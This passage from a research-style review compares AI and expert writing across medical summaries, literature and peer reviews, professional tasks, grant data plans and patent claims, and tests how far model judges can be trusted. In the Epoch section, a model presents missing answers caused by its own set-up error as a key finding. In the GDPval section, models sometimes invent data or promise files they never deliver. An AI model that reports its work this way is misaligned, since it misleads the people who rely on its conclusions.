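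The error counts exclude omissions, which the judge measured with a separate coverage score from 1 to 5. When the team trained one copy of the largest Qwen3 on short restaurant descriptions and another on facts about many subjects, the restaurant copy made fewer errors but left out more. On hockey games, it made no errors, against 0.02 per text for the other copy, but scored 2.56 for coverage against 3.99. The pattern was the same for phones, where it made 0.39 errors against 0.65. Neither this study nor *UniSumEval* had a human baseline, so they show how errors change with model strength but not how models' errors compare with people's.

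### When the panel is short of time

A panel that cannot check everything should start with omissions, at least in clinical summaries, where they make up most of the gap and nearly all of the most harmful errors. Omissions also take less time to check repeatedly, because the list of required facts for each patient can be reused. Suppose a physician needs 20 minutes to list a patient's required facts, 3 minutes to look for them in a letter, and 25 minutes to check a letter's 25 claims. For forty patients with two letters each, the omission check takes about 17 hours and the claim check about 33. Forty letters from a new model then take another 2 hours to check for omissions and nearly 17 to check claim by claim.

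The panel can then limit the claim check to statements that could cause harm if wrong, such as diagnoses, doses and follow-up dates. In *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, Williams, Bains and colleagues (2025) recorded errors by section in summaries by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, and found that the section where an error appeared depended on its type. Checking a few letters in full as a pilot can show which sections need the closest reading.

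Long sources deserve more of the panel's time than short ones because models omit more from them. In *UniSumEval*, nine models' summaries of written documents had about the same average share of correct sentences for short and long texts (92% and 93%), but the share of key facts they included fell from 67% to 32%. A panel that picks patients with short files to save time will miss most of the omissions.

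Software can also direct raters to the relevant parts of a source. When crowd workers in *UniSumEval* saw only highlighted source passages that resembled the sentence they were checking, their agreement was 0.28. It rose to 0.55 when they also saw a model's verdict, and to 0.63 when they saw the model's reasons as well. Some of this increase may come from workers deferring to the same verdict. The researchers included questions with known answers in 20% of the tasks to catch workers who simply accepted it.

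The workers overturned 19% of the errors the model had flagged and found errors in 2.6% of the sentences it had not flagged. Combined with the average of 91% correct sentences, these figures imply that the model flagged about 8% of sentences and caught roughly three quarters of the errors. The true share caught is probably lower, since workers who trusted the model would have missed some of the same errors. An expert panel could check every flagged sentence and a random sample of the others to estimate how many errors the model missed. Flagging does not help with omissions, because there is no sentence to flag.

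## Literature reviews and peer reviews

A literature review sums up what researchers know about a topic. Unlike a discharge summary, it has no fixed source, so its writer has to find the papers, decide which ones matter and explain how they relate. In a peer review, a researcher reads a colleague's manuscript and says what is wrong with it. In 2026, experts clearly preferred literature reviews by humans to those by models, while the former journal editors in a Harvard study mostly preferred a model's peer reviews to those by paid experts.

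### LitReview Arena

For their test of literature reviews, Zhao and colleagues collected more than 3,000 survey articles on AI, published from 2022 to 2025 and each cited more than 50 times. A model condensed each survey's subject into a topic for a new review. Nine AI systems wrote drafts, four of them agents that did extra searching and five ordinary language models.

The 105 raters had all written AI papers. They filled in a questionnaire on their research areas and publications, and the team used the answers to give them topics they knew. Each rater saw two unlabelled drafts side by side in random order and could look up the papers cited in them. On each of five criteria, the rater chose one draft, a tie or "Both Bad", and explained the choice in writing. The team told raters not to treat a long list of citations as good coverage. The raters made about 3,000 judgements.

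On overall utility, meaning which draft a researcher would rather start from, the systems won 208 of 904 comparisons with human drafts (23.0%), excluding ties and "Both Bad". GPT-5.2, from late 2025, had the highest overall rating of the nine systems. The gap in Elo-style points between the human drafts and GPT-5.2 converts into an expected win rate for GPT-5.2 as follows.

Expected win rate = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(gap ÷ 400))

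For overall utility, the 220-point gap gives 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(220/400)), or about 22%.

| Criterion | Gap | GPT-5.2's expected win rate | Agreement between experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | +155 | 29% | 83.3% |
| Claim support | +29 | 46% | 55.6% |
| Paper structure | +180 | 26% | 63.9% |
| Research suggestions | +249 | 19% | 55.6% |
| Overall utility | +220 | 22% | 86.1% |

The 23.0% for all systems should be well below the 22% for GPT-5.2, because the other eight systems have much lower ratings. If all nine had been compared with the human drafts equally often, the ratings would predict a combined win rate of about 5%. Either most of those 904 matches involved the strongest systems, or the ratings exaggerate the gap between the strong and weak systems.

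### Whether models lack synthesis

Zhao and colleagues conclude that models are worst at synthesis, which means organizing a field into a coherent picture and seeing what research is missing. GPT-5.2's results fit this conclusion, since its largest gaps on the four specific criteria are for research suggestions and structure. In a biology pilot, three agents also trailed the human drafts by more on structure (an average of 536 points) and suggestions (485) than on coverage (246). *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) describes a similar weakness in an AI-written review that seemed competent at first but discussed its sources so generally that readers could hardly trace its evidence back to them.

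In the main ratings, however, the other eight systems all trailed the human drafts most on coverage. Sonar Deep Research, for example, was 612 points behind on coverage and 199 behind on research suggestions. Two systems built specifically for literature reviews, which the team tested on a subset of the topics, nearly matched the human drafts on structure.

| Criterion | Gap, Open Deep Research | Gap, SurveyForge |
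|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | +134 | +181 |
| Claim support | +144 | +180 |
| Paper structure | +12 | +38 |
| Research suggestions | +61 | +75 |
| Overall utility | +80 | +107 |

A gap of 12 points means winning about 48 of every 100 comparisons. SurveyForge's design focuses on building an outline, which may explain its small gap on structure. Weak synthesis therefore seems to be a problem for GPT-5.2, and perhaps for general-purpose agents in biology, but not for every system.

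Zhao and colleagues also argue that structure and research suggestions matter most to experts. Their evidence is that the rankings on these criteria correlate with the ranking on overall utility at 0.99 and 0.96, compared with 0.90 for coverage. But each ranking has only ten entries, the human drafts and nine systems, so the difference between 0.99 and 0.90 comes from a few entries swapping places. The published ratings give a correlation of 0.96 for claim support, the same as for research suggestions. Nearly any quality that good systems have and bad ones lack would correlate this highly with overall utility.

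The experts agreed on 86.1% of overall judgements, but on only 63.9% for structure and 55.6% for research suggestions. Two people choosing between two drafts at random would agree half the time. This is another reason to doubt that structure and suggestions decided the overall preference, because experts who agreed on which draft was better overall should then also have agreed on those two criteria. Agreement on coverage was closest to overall agreement.

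All five agreement figures are multiples of 1/36, so they probably come from about 36 pairs of judgements. With a sample that small, the true agreement on research suggestions could be anywhere from about 40% to 70%. Low agreement cannot explain the 249-point gap, because random votes would have produced a gap near zero. It does make a halo effect plausible, in which experts who preferred the human draft for other reasons also favoured its research suggestions. The criteria also overlapped in practice. One expert marked down the coverage of a draft on the brain's dopamine system because it didn't explain that no unified account of that system exists, which is closer to a complaint about synthesis.

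The human drafts are the weakest part of the study. Zhao and colleagues call them expert-written but do not describe how they were produced. If they are the highly cited surveys that supplied the topics, or shortened versions of those surveys, the models were compared with some of the most successful reviews in the field. Each human draft would also fit its topic exactly, giving it an advantage on coverage. Raters who knew the topic might also have recognised the survey despite the blinding.

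### Paid experts against Claude

*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) uses reviews from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays outside experts to comment on unpublished manuscripts. These reviewers read the whole paper and write at least a page and a half of advice to the author, without judging whether a journal should publish it. The study covers 124 manuscripts and 134 human reviews from 2019 to 2026. Of the 74 authors who answered a survey, 88% rated the quality of the review they received as high or very high.

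Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model from 2026, reviewed each manuscript twice, once with the same guidelines as the human reviewers and no tools, and once with a prompt written for the task and web search, which it used 12.4 times per review on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then compared the human and AI reviews overall and in seven areas: theory and idea, methods, weaknesses, framing, communication, figures and tables, and sources. It judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times.

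GPT-5.5 judged Claude's review better overall than the human one in 132 pairs and picked no consistent winner in the other two, according to EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026). According to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *人类审稿被AI一波团灭！哈佛派出最强专家，错误率高达3倍* (2026), Claude won every comparison on weaknesses, methods and sources, 99% on figures and tables, and 92% on each of the other three areas. On a scale from 0 to 10, Claude averaged 8.7 and the human reviewers 6.0. The gap was widest for sources (4.73 for the humans and 9.55 for Claude) and for figures (2.95 and 7.57), which many human reviewers did not mention. Without web search, Claude won only 62% of the comparisons on sources.

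King and Worthington checked whether GPT-5.5's scores favored long reviews or an AI style. Claude still won all 44 pairs in which the reviews were similar in length. Rewriting the human reviews in an AI style, with the same arguments, lowered their average score slightly, from 5.93 to 5.87. These checks rule out the simplest kinds of bias, but a model's ratings can differ from a panel's in other ways. In LitReview Arena, a model judge ranked the human drafts eighth of ten, while experts ranked them first.

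The judgements by people are therefore more informative. Three former editors of leading journals each compared ten pairs blind, and together they chose Claude's review in 26 of 30 judgements (87%). One editor chose Claude's every time. Treating the judgements as independent gives a 95% interval of about 69% to 96%. However, some pairs must have been judged by more than one editor, because 新智元 reports how often the editors agreed with one another. The judgements are therefore not independent, and the 30 may cover as few as ten papers.

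The editors also read only the reviews, not the manuscripts, so they could judge whether a review was thorough and clear but not whether its criticisms were right. Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, adds that the editors may not have been specialists in the papers' fields, that a model had drafted the seven areas, and that the sample contained little qualitative research. He still believes that models are excellent reviewers and uses them on his own drafts.

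King and Worthington had a model check claims from the human reviews and from reviews Claude wrote without tools against the manuscripts. A claim counted as wrong only if the manuscript contradicted it, so reviewers weren't penalized for using outside knowledge. The model judged 152 of 956 human claims wrong (15.9%) and 57 of 1,039 assessments of Claude's claims (5.5%). People rechecked 90 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 87. This is good evidence that Claude misread the manuscripts less often than the experts did.

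Dolan (2026) notes in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that earlier comparisons from 2026 had conflicting results. At *BMJ Open*, ChatGPT's comments on 119 submissions were less specific and less comprehensive than the human reviewers' comments. At a cardiology journal, two blinded editors rated reviews written by Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for 40 manuscripts above the human reviews on five of seven criteria.

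### Scientists rate single criticisms

Raters who know the field and have the paper in front of them can judge more than an editor who sees only the reviews. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) recruited 45 scientists, who spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. Some criticisms came from the journals' own reviewers and some from three models, which could also read the papers' supplementary files and code. For each criticism, the scientists decided whether it was correct, then how significant it was (from 0 to 2), then whether it gave enough evidence. They also picked the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

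| Reviewer | Correct | Significance | Enough evidence | Top marks on all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |

GPT-5.2's criticisms were wrong more often than the best human reviewer's but more significant when they were right. The percentages in the last column favor the models, because the models could make at most five criticisms per paper. The human reviewers had no limit, and a reviewer who also listed typos got a lower percentage. The best human reviewers made about twice as many criticisms with top marks as GPT-5.2 did (544 against 259, counting papers that two scientists rated twice).

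The scientists' overall judgements were less favourable to the models. They rated GPT-5.2's review at least as good as the best human one in 48.6% of cases, and at least as good as the worst in 73.4%. They knew which reviews came from models, so bias against the models may have lowered these figures. They also often disagreed about how significant a criticism was. When two of them rated the same criticism, they gave it the same mark 59.9% of the time (kappa 0.31).

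The experts' most common complaint, in 54 of 260 comments on weaknesses, was that a model did not know what the field considers normal. For example, GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis, and the expert replied that the CERN laboratory keeps such information internal. When two models reviewed the same paper, about 21% of pairs of their criticisms matched, compared with about 3% for two human reviewers, so three AI reviews would give an author less variety than three human ones.

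A much larger survey found similar strengths and weaknesses. The AAAI-26 conference gave each of 22,977 submissions one labelled AI review alongside the human ones. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*, collected 5,834 responses from authors and conference reviewers, who rated reviews from −2 to 2. The AI reviews scored 0.67 points higher than the human ones for finding technical errors and 0.49 higher for suggestions on research design. But they also scored 0.38 higher for overemphasising minor issues and 0.22 higher for containing technical errors of their own. The survey was voluntary, and different mixes of people rated the AI and human reviews, so small differences mean little.

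### Why the two tasks give different results

| Comparison | Model | Human baseline | Judges | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LitReview Arena | GPT-5.2 | Drafts of unknown origin on topics from highly cited surveys | Researchers who knew the topic, blind | Expected win rate of 22% |
| Harvard | Claude Opus 4.8 | Paid reviewers | Editors who had not read the papers, blind | Chosen in 87% of judgements |
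| *Nature* journals | GPT-5.2 | Best of a paper's journal reviewers | Scientists from the subfield, not blind | At least as good in 49% of judgements |

Opus 4.8 being newer than GPT-5.2 can't fully explain the difference in results, because GPT-5.2 itself did much better against the best journal reviewers than against the human literature reviews, even allowing for the ties included in the 49%. Differences in expertise don't explain this either, since judges who knew the subject rated both. They may help explain why the Harvard editors liked AI reviews so much more than the *Nature* scientists did, although the newer model could also account for that.

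The evidence does not separate the difficulty of the task from the strength of the human baseline. A published survey can take several authors months, while a peer reviewer writes a few pages in whatever time they can spare. The ten headache specialists are a more ordinary baseline because they wrote short summaries on request, and raters still chose theirs about twice as often as chance would predict. This suggests literature reviews are harder for models even when the human ones have not been selected for quality. However, the models in that comparison dated from early 2025 and read only abstracts.

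One plausible reason peer review suits models better is that a review is a list of separate points, and an author can ignore a bad one. In a literature review, a poor choice of what to include or how to group it affects everything that follows. A model that checks every figure, statistic and line of code will also find things that a busy reviewer misses. Searching for papers was one of Claude's greatest strengths as a reviewer but the greatest weakness of eight of the nine systems in LitReview Arena. A reviewer only has to find some papers the author missed, whereas the writer of a literature review is expected to find all the important ones.

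A direct test would have researchers write literature reviews and peer reviews under the same time limit, give a current model the same tasks, and have experts in the field rate the results without knowing which came from the model. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, points out that even if models were clearly better than humans at giving authors feedback, that would not settle whether they should help editors decide what to publish.

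## Professional documents and their conventions

A company that orders a contract or a budget, unlike an author who receives a peer review, needs the whole document to be usable and in the form that people in the field expect. OpenAI reported that its April 2026 models matched or beat professionals in more than four fifths of comparisons of such documents. But when a research group held newer models to the standard it sets for its own staff, none met it.

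### The tasks in GDPval

*GDPval* covers 44 occupations from the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US gross domestic product. In each sector, Patwardhan and colleagues picked the occupations with the largest total wages whose work is mostly digital. They counted an occupation as digital if GPT-4o classified at least 60% of its duties that way. Workers in these occupations earn about $3 trillion a year in total. The tasks exclude manual work and work that depends on talking to other people, private personal data or proprietary software.

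The professionals who wrote the tasks had at least four years' experience in their occupation and 14 on average. They passed a video interview, a background check and a quiz. Each wrote a request based on their own work, attached any files it needed and supplied a finished deliverable, which became the human baseline. Experts reviewed every task at least three times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but professionals graded the models' work on only 220 of them, five from each occupation. Half of those take a professional five hours or more, and the longest takes 100 hours.

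The graders, other people from the same occupation, read the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled deliverables. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok occasionally identified itself by name.

The same professional wrote both the request and the baseline deliverable, and so knew exactly what the client wanted. This favours the human baseline, though probably less than in *EuroExec*, where the human writers knew the checklists.

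### The 2025 results

On *GDPval*, the best model in September 2025, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons. Parity on this measure is above 50%, because both sides get credit for a tie. If two equally good writers tied in a fifth of comparisons and split the rest, each would win 40% and tie 20%, for a total of 60%. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, notes that the public leaderboard has one figure for wins and another for wins plus ties, so two models should be compared on the same figure.

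Earlier models were much further behind. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a win rate of 12.5%, and GPT-5, from August 2025, had 39.0%.

Graders in *GDPval* liked Claude's work for its layout and GPT-5's for its accuracy. Claude did best on PDFs, spreadsheets and presentations. GPT-5 did best on plain text, but win rates for that format were low. Plain text is the format in *GDPval* closest to a discharge letter or a summary, and visual design can't make up for weak content in it. The low win rates may reflect harder tasks as much as weaker writing, though, because the occupations that deliver plain text differ from those that deliver spreadsheets.

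Claude, Gemini and Grok lost mainly because they failed to follow instructions, sometimes in very basic ways. Gemini and Grok often promised a file and never supplied it, ignored the data they were given, or used the wrong format. GPT-5 and Grok made the fewest accuracy errors, but every model sometimes invented data or miscalculated.

Some of GPT-5's formatting errors were easy to fix. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and the model looked at its own pages only 15% of the time. The researchers wrote a longer prompt that told it, among other things, to turn each page into an image and look at it before submitting. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points.

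Models did best on tasks that take a professional less than two hours, and their win rates fell steadily as the tasks got longer.

### How bad the losing documents were

A model's losing document may be only slightly worse than a good one, or it may be useless. Patwardhan and colleagues gave a sample of GPT-5's losing documents to other professionals from the same occupations and asked how bad they were. The last figure below is what is left after subtracting the others.

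| Verdict on a document that had lost | Share |
|---|---|
| Catastrophic, meaning harmful or dangerously wrong | About 3% |
| Bad and unfit for use | About 26% |
| Better than the professional's after all | 23% |
| Usable, but weaker than the professional's | About 48% |

GPT-5 lost at most 61% of its comparisons, so up to 18% of its documents were unfit for use, and up to 2% were catastrophic. If every document that won or tied was usable, at least 82% of GPT-5's documents were usable, although its win rate was only 39%.

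The 23% of verdicts that were reversed is consistent with how often professionals disagree, since two graders of the same comparison agreed 71% of the time.

### From 47.6% to 84.9%

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026) lists much higher figures than those of September 2025.

| Model | Figure published | Wins or ties |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | September 2025 | 47.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | April 2026 | 67.3% |
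| Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 80.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | April 2026 | 83.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 84.9% |

Ties can't explain the rise. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons with professionals, so it won more than it lost unless about 70% or more were ties.

It is less certain that the two figures come from the same kind of grading. Professionals did all of the grading for the 2025 results. Epoch AI describes the public leaderboard's scores as blind judgements by an expert in the field, but OpenAI's table lists the 84.9% without naming the graders. *GDPval* also has an automated grader, and if OpenAI used something similar here, part of the rise could come from models learning what such a grader scores highly. Developers could also have tuned their newer models on the 220 tasks, since OpenAI published the requests and files in 2025.

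### Epoch AI's standard for its own staff

In October 2026, Epoch AI published a test of whether models could do its employees' work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six leading models each attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background information as a new employee. It got one attempt at each task and no help.

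*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports scores on a rubric of what Epoch expects from a colleague's work. The two best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the items on average. Only a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the task. Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision if an employee had submitted it.

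One task was to run a pilot experiment on other models. GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on how much text they could produce (their token budget), and 22% of the runs ended without an answer. A careful researcher would have noticed the mistake and rerun the experiment, but GPT-6 Astra presented the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Because the fault was in the set-up, an expert who saw only the conclusions could easily have believed them.

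In another task, Fable 5.1 had to design a graphic after seeing many examples of Epoch's style. Its chart had too much information to communicate anything clearly, while an Epoch designer's was clean and simple. Models generally did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or infer a pattern from examples. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, struggled even with the clearly defined tasks.

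Epoch's 65% is the share of a standard that the models met, and people don't always meet such standards either, so it doesn't measure how far the models were behind Epoch's employees. Even *EuroExec*'s human writers missed a few checklist items, and the lawyers who drafted contract clauses often fell short on the first attempt. Epoch also removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. If all the tasks counted equally, restoring it with full marks would raise the 65% by only about three points.

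In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested those two newer models and four others in November. None met the employee standard, even though Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra have the highest scores on Epoch's own index of AI capabilities.

### Winning comparisons and failing the standard

A document can win a comparison and still be flawed. Suppose a care plan has to meet 20 requirements, and the model's plan meets 18 while the nurse's meets 17. Graders may well prefer the model's plan, but an employer who insists on all 20 will reject both. Even a writer who meets each requirement 97% of the time, independently of the others, produces a plan that meets all 20 only 54% of the time.

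The tasks also differ in how much the model has to work out. A *GDPval* request contains the full context, whereas a new employee at Epoch has to find out what matters. Patwardhan and colleagues tested the effect of missing context by cutting the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out details such as where to find a figure in the attached files or how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it had trouble working out what was missing.

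The Remote Labor Index consists of real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video, audio and data analysis, and human evaluators compare each model's work with a paid professional's. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, GPT-5.5 did at least as well as the professional on 6.3% of the projects. On *GDPval*, the same model won or tied 84.9% of comparisons. Both tests count ties, so most of the difference probably comes from the choice of tasks. Few of the Index's projects consist of text. Fable 5 scored 15.8% on the Index, and Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives its July 2026 figure as 16.1%.

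Even when a model's win rate is very high, professionals still have a lot of work, because someone has to check which documents are good. Patwardhan and colleagues estimate how long a task takes if a professional reads the model's attempt and redoes the work when it isn't good enough.

Expected time = model's time + review time + (1 − win rate) × professional's time

On average, a professional takes 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review the model's attempt, while GPT-5 takes about four minutes to produce one. If the professional does the task whenever the model's attempt fails, GPT-5's win rate of 39% gives an average total of 4 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, only 11% less than doing the task alone. A success rate of 84.9% would reduce the total to about 174 minutes, 109 of them spent on review. The estimate ignores the harm from catastrophic mistakes that the reviewer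 misses.

### What a data management plan has to contain

Many requirements set by employers and funders are conventions of the field, which an outsider can break without noticing. For example, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, has required grant applicants since January 2023 to submit a data management plan explaining how they will store and share their data.

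*Evaluating the Performance of LLMs in Drafting NIH Data Management Plans* (Zeinali, O'Neil and colleagues, 2026) divides the NIH's 2023 template into 29 pieces of information. The template's six parts cover the type of data, the software needed to use it, standards, storage and timing, access, and oversight.

Suppose a team planning to record the heartbeats of 200 patients writes in its draft plan, "We will deposit the recordings in a suitable repository after publication." The sentence is clear, grammatical and polite to the reader. A data librarian would check it against the template's requirements for storage and timing.

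| Required information | What the draft offers |
|---|---|
| The name of the repository | "A suitable repository" |
| How others will find and identify the data | Nothing |
| When the data will become available | "After publication", which is too late |
| How long the data will stay available | Nothing |

The date is wrong because the data must be available by the time an associated paper appears, or by the end of the grant. A better version would name an archive such as PhysioNet, which holds recordings of this kind, and state that the dataset will have a permanent identifier. It would also commit the researchers to releasing the recordings with the first paper, or by the end of the grant if that comes sooner, and to keeping them available for at least ten years.

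The librarian then has to compare this part of the plan with the others. If the patients consented only to heart research, the team can't offer the recordings for unrestricted download. The part on access should describe how outside researchers apply, and the part on data types should explain which recordings the team will hold back and why. Each part could look fine to a rater who doesn't read the others. The right answer can also depend on which NIH institute receives the plan, because the choice of repository varies between institutes.

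### Plans by applicants and by two models

Zeinali and colleagues took 26 sample plans from the NIH website, all from real grant proposals, and had two older models, GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3, write plans for the same projects. The prompt contained the NIH's template, the name of the institute, the applicant's own description of the data and, for studies of people, the type of consent. Then 21 people, most of them librarians or other research support staff, rated the plans for ten of the projects. Each person read three plans for three different projects, one by an applicant, one by GPT-4.1 and one by Llama 3.3, without knowing who had written which.

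| Writer | Satisfied raters, of 21 | Errors marked per plan | Raters who thought a model wrote it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 19 | 2.3 | 3 |
| NIH applicants | 9 | 7.0 | 7 |
| Llama 3.3 | 4 | 7.3 | 15 |

GPT-4.1 had the highest average rating for every part of the plan. Raters took its plans for human work more often than the applicants' own, so prejudice against AI can't have hurt its ratings much. The average ratings of the applicants and Llama 3.3 did not differ significantly (P = .70), but 21 raters are too few to show that they were equally good. The applicants had higher ratings than Llama for storage, access and oversight. The two models had similar scores on ROUGE, which measures word overlap, with 0.28 for GPT-4.1 and 0.26 for Llama.

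Zeinali and colleagues report that lack of clarity and missing content were the most common faults for all three writers, but the totals were very different. Raters marked missing content about 32 times in the 21 applicants' plans they read and about 5 times in GPT-4.1's. A model that fills in every line of a template has an advantage on missing content, and busy applicants probably gave the form less attention.

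The raters could not check whether the plans were true, because they did not have the grant proposals. The models didn't have them either, so GPT-4.1 could choose a repository, a file format and a release date that no researcher had agreed to, and still get full marks for completeness. An applicant who left something vague may not have decided it yet. Funding agencies use the plans to hold researchers to their promises, and Zeinali and colleagues point out that researchers have to understand a plan and accept it as one they can commit to. The study is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could follow the conventions of these plans, but weaker evidence that its plans would have served the projects better.

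From the end of May 2026, the NIH uses a simpler template made up mostly of yes-or-no questions. A panel that still scored plans with a rubric based on the 2023 template would reward explanations the NIH no longer asks for.

### Patent claims

In a patent application, the conventions also have legal force. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the patent's owner can stop others from making or selling. Suppose a model drafts these claims for a new drinking bottle:

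1. A bottle comprising a body, a lid and a valve in the lid.
2. The bottle of claim 1, wherein the valve is silicone.
3. The bottle of claim 2, wherein the spring closes the valve.

A patent attorney on an expert panel might first check the use of "a" and "the". A claim introduces each part with "a", which attorneys call the antecedent, and refers back to it with "the". Suppose claim 3 mentions "the spring", but there is no spring in claims 1 or 2. A patent examiner would probably object that it is unclear which spring the claim means, though most general readers wouldn't notice the error. The attorney would rewrite the claim as "The bottle of claim 2, further comprising a spring that closes the valve."

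Next, the attorney checks which claims depend on which. Claim 2 refers to claim 1, so it covers only bottles with everything in claim 1 and a silicone valve. Claim 3 adds a spring to claim 2. Claim 1 covers a competitor's bottle with a rubber valve and a spring, but claim 3 does not. If the spring is the clever part of the invention, claim 3 should refer directly to claim 1. The narrower claims are there in case the broad one fails. If someone finds an older bottle with a valve in its lid, claim 1 is lost, but the claim with the spring may survive.

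The attorney also checks the claims against the description, the longer part of the application that explains the invention. The description has to support everything the claims cover, so claim 3 fails if the description never mentions a spring. This is like checking a discharge letter against the ward notes, except that the claims can also leave out too much. If the description covers both silicone and rubber valves but silicone is the only material mentioned in the claims, the inventor has no fallback claim for a rubber valve.

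General criteria for good writing can mislead raters of patent claims. An editor who dislikes repetition might change one mention of "the valve" to "the flap" in a claim for a bottle, and a court could then wonder whether the bottle has two separate parts. By convention, each claim is also a single sentence, even if it runs to half a page. A rubric for patent claims therefore has to tell raters not to penalize repeated terms or long sentences.

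Scoring also requires a rule for counting an error that carries over from one claim to others. Claims 2 and 3 include everything in claim 1, so a missing antecedent in claim 1 is a fault in all three. In a set with one independent claim and nine that depend on it, the writer could lose one point or ten for the same error.

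## Whether a model can replace the expert panel

A model judge is much faster and cheaper than an expert panel, but whether researchers can trust its scores depends on the criterion, how they set up the judge, and whose texts they compare. The choice of texts matters because a judge can rank models in nearly the same order as experts do and still rank human writing far too low.

### How to test a judge

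Researchers give the model judge texts that a panel has already scored, along with the rubric and source material the panel used. They then measure how often the judge agrees with an expert and how often two experts agree with each other. Agreement between experts is the standard to meet, since a hospital that replaced one physician on its panel with another would get no higher agreement.

Patwardhan and colleagues score each pairwise comparison as 1 if the grader prefers the model's document, 0 if the grader prefers the professional's, and 0.5 for a tie.

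Agreement = 1 − |expert's verdict − judge's verdict|

If the expert prefers the model's document and the judge calls a tie, their agreement is scored as 0.5. A bad judge can have high average agreement if one side nearly always wins. GPT-4o had a win rate of only 12.5% on *GDPval*, so a judge that always chose the professional's document without reading it would have agreed with the experts about 87% of the time.

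A stricter method, the alternative annotator test, checks whether the judge could take an expert's place. Researchers leave out one expert at a time and see whether the judge or that expert comes closer to the rest of the panel's ratings. The judge passes if it does at least as well as half of the experts, after a small allowance for being cheaper.

*BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues, 2026) used this test on 45 solutions to German law exam cases. People wrote 15 of them unaided and 15 with AI help, and models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers marked each solution blind. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-5.4-mini, also had a reference solution and a rubric with ten criteria. Its marks correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average and differed from it by only 0.01 points out of 100 on average. The reviewers disagreed widely, and their highest and lowest marks for the same solution were 23.9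 points apart on average.

The judge passed the test on the human-written solutions, where it did as well as three of the five reviewers, but on the models' solutions it did not do as well as any of them. The other five judges the team tried also did worse on the models' solutions. This matters because researchers mostly want judges to score model text. Neither result is firm, since each reviewer marked at most 21 solutions and the test calls for 50 to 100.

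### The judge that reversed the experts' order

Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B, an open Chinese model, as a judge on 500 of their comparisons of literature reviews. They gave it a short prompt with the same five questions the experts had answered and converted its choices into Elo-style points. These are some of the ratings for overall utility.

| Writer | Experts' rating | Judge's rating |
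|---|---|---|
| Human drafts | 1,669 | 310 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1,449 | 2,490 |
| Sonar Deep Research | 1,286 | 2,096 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1,136 | 1,068 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 400 | 165 |

The experts rated the human drafts 220 points above GPT-5.2, while the judge rated them 2,180 points below it. On the scale used for chess ratings, a writer that far behind would win about one comparison in 280,000. The exact gap means little, because ratings become extreme when one side almost always wins, but the judge must have rejected the human drafts very consistently.

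Zhao and colleagues also compared Qwen's choices with those of a second judge, DeepSeek-V3.2.

| Criterion | Judge and expert agree | Two experts agree | Two judges agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literature coverage | 58.6% | 83.3% | 78.3% |
| Claim support | 55.4% | 55.6% | 74.7% |
| Paper structure | 59.8% | 63.9% | 74.7% |
| Research suggestions | 62.0% | 55.6% | 73.9% |
| Overall utility | 60.6% | 86.1% | 74.7% |

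On overall utility, the judge agrees with the experts clearly less often than they agree with one another. On research suggestions, it agrees with the experts more often than they agree with one another, so it would pass the usual test. The experts' agreement rate probably comes from a small sample, and the judge automatically gets half credit whenever the expert chose neither draft. Even so, a judge can meet the agreement standard and still be badly wrong about human writing, since on research suggestions it ranked the human drafts eighth of ten, while the experts ranked them first.

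### Why agreement between models proves little

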